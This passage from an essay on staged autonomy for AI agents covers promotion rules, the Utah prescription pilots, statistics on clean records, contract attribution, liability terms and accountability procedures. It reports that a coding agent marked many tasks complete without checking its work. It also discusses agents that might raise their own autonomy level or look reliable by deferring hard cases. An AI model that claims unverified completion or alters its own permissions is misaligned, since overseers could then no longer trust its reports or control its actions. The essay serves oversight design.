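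Khan and K S measured how far one current agent was from this target, using 45 sessions in which one developer worked with GitHub Copilot between April and October 2026. An estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, but only 136 (42.2%) had a check between the edit and the claim. The software counted checks that ran and failed, so 42.2% overstates how often the work passed a check. Results may differ for other developers' agents.

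The purchasing firm can easily apply the same idea. It should count "order placed" only when it has the supplier's confirmation, and "parts delivered" only when it has the warehouse's receipt.

Khan and K S also propose rerunning a fixed set of tasks after changes such as a model upgrade and lowering the level automatically if the results get worse. They built and tested the software that records the evidence, but not the software that would grant or withdraw a level.

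### Who may change the level

In *The Agentic Company OS*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) also give each skill its own level, which they store in a file that describes the skill. There are four levels, ranging from the lowest, where the agent only drafts actions, to the highest, where it acts freely and people audit the results later. A sales agent could have the highest level for assessing potential customers and the lowest for negotiating contracts, even during the same call.

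Only a person may raise a level. A simple program with fixed rules may lower one after a severe failure, and no language-model agent may edit the level. When the agent tries to act, ordinary code reads the level from a verified copy of the file, so an agent cannot raise its level by changing its working copy. Some actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, need approval at every level.

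Larsen and Moghaddam leave open what evidence should justify a promotion. They suggest judging a deployment mainly by how quickly it reaches full autonomy, while also tracking failures and reversals. This seems unwise, because a manager judged on speed has a reason to promote the agent too early.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves what a set of rules for changing agents' autonomy can guarantee. The model contains a supervisor, several agents and an orchestrator that checks every change against a fixed limit. An agent can gain autonomy only in a joint step, which needs every party's vote and the supervisor's signature on the exact result. Between joint steps, an agent that has autonomy can make changes alone if they stay within the limit.

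The supervisor can withdraw autonomy without anyone else's vote, but the withdrawal must leave the signed record unchanged and give no agent more autonomy, and the supervisor's own voting rule must accept it. For example, if the purchasing manager's software refused all changes while any order was open, the manager couldn't stop the agent in the middle of a bad purchase. Gopinath proposes either proving that the voting rule always accepts a withdrawal when one is appropriate, or adding a separate way to revoke autonomy.

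One of Gopinath's examples can be adapted to purchasing. Two helpers share a budget of 10,000 euros, and the manager signs only for totals up to 5,000. The first helper spends 2,000 with the manager's signature, and the same joint step gives the second helper autonomy. The second helper then spends 6,000 alone, which the orchestrator allows because the total of 8,000 is within the budget. The manager withdraws the helper's autonomy, but the money has already been spent, and the signed record still shows 2,000. A firm that grants autonomy should therefore set the fixed limit at an amount it can afford to lose, because the manager's lower limit no longer applies.

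| Scheme | What raises a level | What lowers it | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, and a person's authorisation | Software, after too many corrections or unfamiliar work | Quality of answers |
| Khan and K S | Evidence that the agent's finished work was checked | Software, when results get worse | How often one developer's agent left work unchecked |
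| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision | A person, or software after a severe failure | Nothing yet |
| Gopinath | A joint step that every party accepts | The supervisor, if its voting rule allows | A computer-checked proof about the model, but no deployed system |

### Staged autonomy for prescriptions in Utah

The state of Utah is trying out staged autonomy with real patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The pilot has three stages:

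1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions alone, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

(The second stage is "covering 500 patients" according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which could also mean 500 more.)

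Throughout, the AI chooses only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including the company, to sign any change, so the company can't loosen its safety protocol by itself.

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. According to Medical Economics (2026), physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles that class alone. After that, they review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI thus has something close to a separate level of autonomy for each skill, since a good record with blood pressure drugs doesn't give it autonomy over antidepressants. Stanford FSI's *Utah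 Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the stages differently, with immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.

About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk of each reported disagreement between its AI and the clinicians, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are more useful for deciding whether to promote the AI than a count of disagreements, which would treat a trivial difference in dosage the same as a dangerous one.

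In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce responded in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Nolla Health worked with the medical board before its own launch.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the acne pilot's first 100 prescriptions contain no failures. By the formula that the firm used in its tests before deployment, the highest failure rate still plausible after *n* clean cases is

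1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% failure rate would mean 300 failures in 10,000 prescriptions, so the first 100 patients can rule out only a fairly bad system. Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If the agreement rate were exactly 96% and every disagreement counted as a failure, the chance of no failures in 100 patients would be 1.7%. Reviewers therefore need to agree in advance on which disagreements are serious enough to delay a promotion.

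A record with a few failures can also be weak evidence. The purchasing agent that needed 2 corrections in its last 50 orders could still have a true correction rate of 12%, the same as in its first window.

These calculations assume that cases are independent. Software often repeats the same mistake, so 100 similar orders may contain much less information than 100 varied ones. If the purchasing agent's 100 orders were 20 orders placed five times each, the plausible failure rate would be about 14%.

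They also assume that nothing changes. A model update breaks this assumption because the old record describes the previous version. If that version handled 500 orders without a failure and the new one has handled 50, also without a failure, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 5.8%. New instructions or tools can have the same effect.

Instead of waiting for another 450 orders, the firm can give the new version the information from the 500 old orders and check its decisions. If they are all correct, the limit is 0.6% again, as long as those orders still resemble the firm's current purchases and nobody used them to tune the new version. But a replay can't show how a supplier would have answered a message the old version never sent, so the manager should still approve the new version's first live negotiations.

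A small sample can take a long time to reveal a problem after a promotion. The manager of a level 3 agent checks five random orders a week. If 5% of orders start to go wrong, the manager has a 23% chance of seeing a bad one in any week, and needs 12 weeks to reach a 95% chance. With 20 checks a week, it takes 3 weeks. The firm should check more orders in the first month after a promotion or an update, and fewer after that.

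### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also lower its own autonomy for a single case by asking for help. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic's AI defers to a clinician when it is uncertain or detects something unusual. A purchasing agent does the same when it asks its manager about a change to a supplier's bank details. An agent shouldn't need permission to ask, because asking only returns a decision to the manager.

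It is best to report an agent's requests for help separately. If the firm counts each request as a correction, the agent's developer has a reason to make it ask less. If the firm ignores requests, an agent can look excellent by handing over everything difficult. Suppose the agent asks about 30 of 100 orders and handles the other 70 without a failure. Its failure rate on orders it handles alone could plausibly be as high as 4.2%, and the record contains no evidence about how it would have handled the 30 it asked about. If a later version asks about only 10, the firm needs new evidence for the 20 orders the agent no longer refers to the manager.

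Asking for help also works only if the agent notices that it is uncertain. The firm can test this by mixing in unusual orders, such as one with a delivery address in another country, and counting how many the agent refers to the manager.

### How promotion goes wrong

A correction rate can fall because the agent has improved or because the manager has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend planting errors, like the test order for 1,000 parts described earlier. Suppose the manager corrects 4% of orders but catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%. If real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the true error rate is about 4% / 0.4 = 10%, so the agent should stay at level 2.

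Reviewers may also have too much to read. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites a Faros AI report on more than 10,000 software developers, in which AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged code changes and 91% more review time. It also cites a trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20% faster. Those tools are old, but the trial is a good reason not to base an agent's promotion on its manager's feeling that it is working well.

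These figures, like those from the Copilot sessions, don't show whether individual users approve more and interrupt less as they gain experience. Even if they do, that alone wouldn't justify promoting the agent, because experienced users might approve more after learning which tasks suit it or after becoming careless. The firm should record the manager's approvals, interruptions and time spent on each order, and compare them with the results of the planted errors.

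An agent can also earn a higher level of autonomy on easy work and then use it on hard work. Three hundred orders for standard bolts are little evidence of how well the agent will buy custom parts, even if the firm calls both "purchasing". The firm should define each skill narrowly enough that past orders resemble future ones.

For the purchasing agent, the rules could look like this.

| Change | Condition | Who decides |
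|---|---|---|
| Level 2 to level 3, for standard parts only | 300 varied orders without a serious failure, at most 5% corrected in the last 50, and the manager caught at least 18 of 20 planted errors | The head of purchasing |
| Level 3 to level 2, after mistakes | One serious failure, or 6 corrections in the last 50 orders checked | Software, immediately |
| Level 3 to level 2, for any other reason | The manager has a concern | The manager alone |
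| Level 3 to level 2, after an update | A new model, new instructions or new tools | Software, until the new version passes a replay of the 300 orders and the head of purchasing approves |
| Level 3 to level 2, for lack of evidence | The manager has missed two weekly checks in a row | Software, until the manager catches up and the head of purchasing approves |

With 300 clean orders, the plausible rate of serious failures is about 1%. The head of purchasing decides on promotions rather than the manager, because the manager would benefit from having fewer orders to approve.

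## Deciding who answers for a broken agreement

A firm can lower its agent's level of autonomy after a bad month, but this doesn't compensate a supplier that never received its 1,000 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law doesn't generally recognise an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, so the supplier can't claim from the agent. It has to claim from a person or a firm, and which one may not be obvious.

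### Whose order it is

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on international trade law, is a set of rules that states can enact. It treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own. Under these rules, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, so two agents can conclude a binding sale without either manager taking part.

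Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action it was. For example, they could agree that an order counts as the firm's only if it carries the firm's digital signature. Without an agreed procedure, the action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the purchasing firm rents its agent from a software company, the order for 100 parts is still the firm's, because the firm set the budget and wanted the parts.

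The firm can't escape an order just because the result surprised it. If its agent orders 1,000 parts instead of 100, the order is still the firm's. Article 8, written for states that want a specific rule on surprises, gives the firm some protection. The supplier may not rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected its agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. A supplier that has sold the firm 100 parts every month should probably ask before shipping 1,000, but it has less reason to ask about an order for 120.

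The first condition may be hard to meet for a firm that tests its agents properly. If the agent added an extra zero in 3 of 300 test runs, the firm can hardly argue that nobody could have expected the error. Skipping the tests wouldn't help, because the condition depends on what the firm could reasonably have expected.

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a surprise of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on an exchange, one company's program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller sued. The majority held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, they examined what the seller's programmer knew, since the program did only what the programmer had written. That approach is much less helpful for a language-model agent, whose developer doesn't choose its individual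 responses. Article 8 avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on the parties and what they should have known.

No state is recorded as having enacted the new Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status overview of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, though a state could have used the text without appearing there. More than 90 states had enacted the older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, by the time UNCITRAL adopted the new one in 2024. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth text aims to help countries adopt the later model laws too.

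Firms can write attribution rules into their contracts without waiting for their legislatures to act. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 draft of standard terms for this, which the European Law Institute had not approved.

The Model Law leaves other law to decide the consequences of a breach and any claim the firm may have against the company that provided its agent, so attribution doesn't settle who finally bears the loss.

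### What developers accept in their terms of service

A firm that wants to recover money from its agent's developer has to start with the contract between them. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including OpenAI's, GitHub Copilot and Claude. The terms for purchasing agents may differ, but they probably follow a similar pattern, since some of the same companies supply the underlying models.

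The documents generally give users rights in what the tool produces and make them responsible for checking it. Beyond that, the providers differ in how much risk they pass on:

- GitHub makes users fully responsible for ensuring that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights.
- Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that arise from their use of the tools.
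- Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at 100 dollars or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.
- OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

Suppose the purchasing firm had paid 240 dollars for its agent under terms like Anthropic's. If the agent ordered 9,000 euros' worth of the wrong parts, the firm could recover at most 240 dollars from the developer. A larger company may be able to negotiate better terms, and national law may override some of these clauses, particularly for consumers.

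Treude also found that the documents restrict how people use the tools but provide no technical mechanism to enforce the restrictions, leaving that to users and their organisations. Treude did not test the products, so this finding covers only the documents. OpenAI's terms mention filtering and safety features, so some technical controls exist. But a purchasing firm still needs its own runtime gate, because a ban in the developer's terms may not stop the agent from doing what the terms forbid.

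Treude mainly objects that the terms treat everything an agent does as its user's act, however little the user was involved. The Model Law takes much the same approach to contracts. That is reasonable for the supplier, who cannot know which company's software made the mistake. It is less fair to the firm, because the developer may be the only one able to fix the fault.

### Accountability as a procedure

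Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, treat accountability as a process between two parties. One party notices a failure and demands an account from the party responsible for the task, who explains what happened. The two discuss it, and the first party then judges the matter and chooses a remedy. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to be able to take either role.

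The party giving the account needs records from the time of the task. Cranefield and Oren list the state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered, its choice and reasons, and the results. The table adds what a purchasing firm and its supplier would need for the other steps.

| Step | What happens | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The buyer notices a failure and asks the supplier to explain | The agreed terms, the warehouse's receipt and the buyer's losses |
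| Account | The supplier explains what its agent did | What the agent knew, its options, choices and reasons, and the results |
| Discussion | The buyer asks questions and checks the answers with others | Messages with their times, the carrier's receipts, and the version of each agent's model and instructions |
| Judgment | The buyer or the marketplace decides whether the supplier is at fault | The rules in force that day, normal practice in the trade and earlier judgments |
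| Remedy | The supplier puts things right | Payments made, rules changed and later results |

Messages, receipts and tool calls are better evidence than the agent's stated reasons.

An account should be judged against what the parties agreed, even if a better result was possible. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25 has nothing to answer for. An inquiry also takes time. If one delivery is late and the contract provides for a 50-euro refund, the buyer should probably just take the refund. After the third late delivery in a month, finding out why is worth the time.

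Sanctions, which earlier sections covered as deterrents, are only one possible remedy. The others are to correct the failure, compensate the person harmed and prevent a repetition. A remedy can make sense even if nobody is at fault. In a hypothetical earthquake, a robot delivers supplies hours late because its map did not show an obstacle. The robot had not requested a new map because its rules allowed that only when the current map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator accepts this explanation, shortens the limit to one hour and sends another vehicle with the supplies.

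The operator also orders more frequent mapping flights and postpones the drones' maintenance to make time for them. A few days later, several drones stop working. Cranefield and Oren use the scenario to illustrate the procedure, which they have not tested with real agents, but it also shows how a remedy can cause a new problem. They also worry that each inquiry will add another rule for everyone, including agents that never had the problem.

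### A late delivery, step by step

Suppose the 100 parts arrive on day 13 instead of day 10, and the order provides for a 50-euro refund. The purchasing agent demands an explanation. The supplier's agent replies that it handed the parts to the carrier on day 8, so the carrier must have been slow. But the carrier's receipt is dated day 11. The buyer asks about this, and the supplier's records show that its agent had promised the same parts to two customers and served the other one first.

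The supplier owes the refund because its agent's promises count as its own commitments. To prevent this from happening again, it could make its order system reserve stock as soon as the agent promises it. Whether the supplier can recover anything from the agent's developer depends on their contract and on whether the developer said the agent would check whether stock had already been promised.

With other records, the result would be different.

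| What the records show | Who answers to the buyer | Who may have to reimburse whom |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent promised the same parts twice | The supplier | The agent's developer may owe the supplier, within the limits of its terms |
| The carrier received the parts on day 8 and took 5 days instead of 2 | The supplier, and the carrier too if it made its own commitment to the buyer | The carrier may owe the supplier |
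| The purchasing agent gave the wrong address | Probably nobody, since the buyer caused the delay | The purchasing agent's developer may owe the buyer, within the limits of its terms |
| A road closed, and the contract excuses the delay | Nobody | Nobody, though the parties may want to change the route |

The buyer can claim from the supplier without working out how the supplier, its carrier and its developer divide the blame. Inside the purchasing firm, someone should also answer for the decision to trust the agent. If the agent gave the wrong address after being promoted to level 3, that person is the head of purchasing, who approved the promotion.

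### The Accountability Horizon

This way of assigning responsibility might break down if agents became autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that beyond a certain threshold, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

1. A party bears responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
2. A party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome that it could have predicted when it acted.
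3. At least one party bears more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Such loops are common. For example, a manager and an agent form one when the manager rejects an order and the agent revises it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent on two scales from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. They multiply the two. Let *a* be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and *k* the number of people and agents in the smallest loop. According to the theorem's main lemma, some outcomes depend only on the members of this loop, and no member can predict them with a probability above 1 − *a*. By condition 2, the shares then total at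 most *k*(1 − *a*). Condition 4 requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

*a* > 1 − 1/*k*.

For a manager and a purchasing agent, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.8 and 0.9, then *a* = 0.72. Each party can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, or 56% together, so 44% belongs to nobody.

The theorem also assumes that the feedback settles into a single stable result, that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed, and that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of following human wishes and acting autonomously. Language-model agents don't always settle, as with the two that exchanged clarifications for eleven days. On an open marketplace, trading partners also change from one order to the next.

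Even where these assumptions hold, a working agent is unlikely to cross the threshold. The smallest possible loop has a threshold of 0.5, so the agent would have to act outside what its supervisor would approve more than half the time. A level 3 purchasing agent that orders freely but makes choices its manager would accept 95% of the time scores 0.05 for executive autonomy. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples, which use invented figures, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents 0.621, both below their threshold of 0.667. Only a hypothetical, more autonomous version of the trading system exceeds it, at 0.700. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems that behaved as the theorem predicts, but this tests only whether their calculations match their model.

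The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Responsibility should therefore be easier to assign when more parties are involved, although most people find the opposite in large organisations.

The lemma about prediction has a more serious problem because it wrongly assumes that an agent with hidden beliefs is unpredictable. If the purchasing agent chooses Supplier A 95% of the time for reasons its manager can't see, the manager can still predict the choice with 95% confidence. The proof limits how much one party's information reveals about the outcome, not how likely the outcome was in the first place.

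Condition 2 also gives strange results for rare harms, even without AI. Suppose a supplier uses a carrier that is late for 5% of deliveries, and both firms know this. When a delivery is late, each can bear at most 5% of the responsibility, so at least 90% belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the parties' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.1.

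The condition is more plausible for moral blame than for payment. Philosophers have argued about a "responsibility gap" since 2004, when Andreas Matthias claimed that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does if nobody could have predicted it. Others, such as Peter Königs, doubt that such gaps are a real problem. The theorem can't settle that dispute, because it assumes that responsibility can't exceed foresight.

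Commercial contracts usually don't make that assumption. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. In a simpler case, the supplier in the example promised a 50-euro refund if the parts were late, so it owes the full 50 euros even if the chance of a delay was only 5%.
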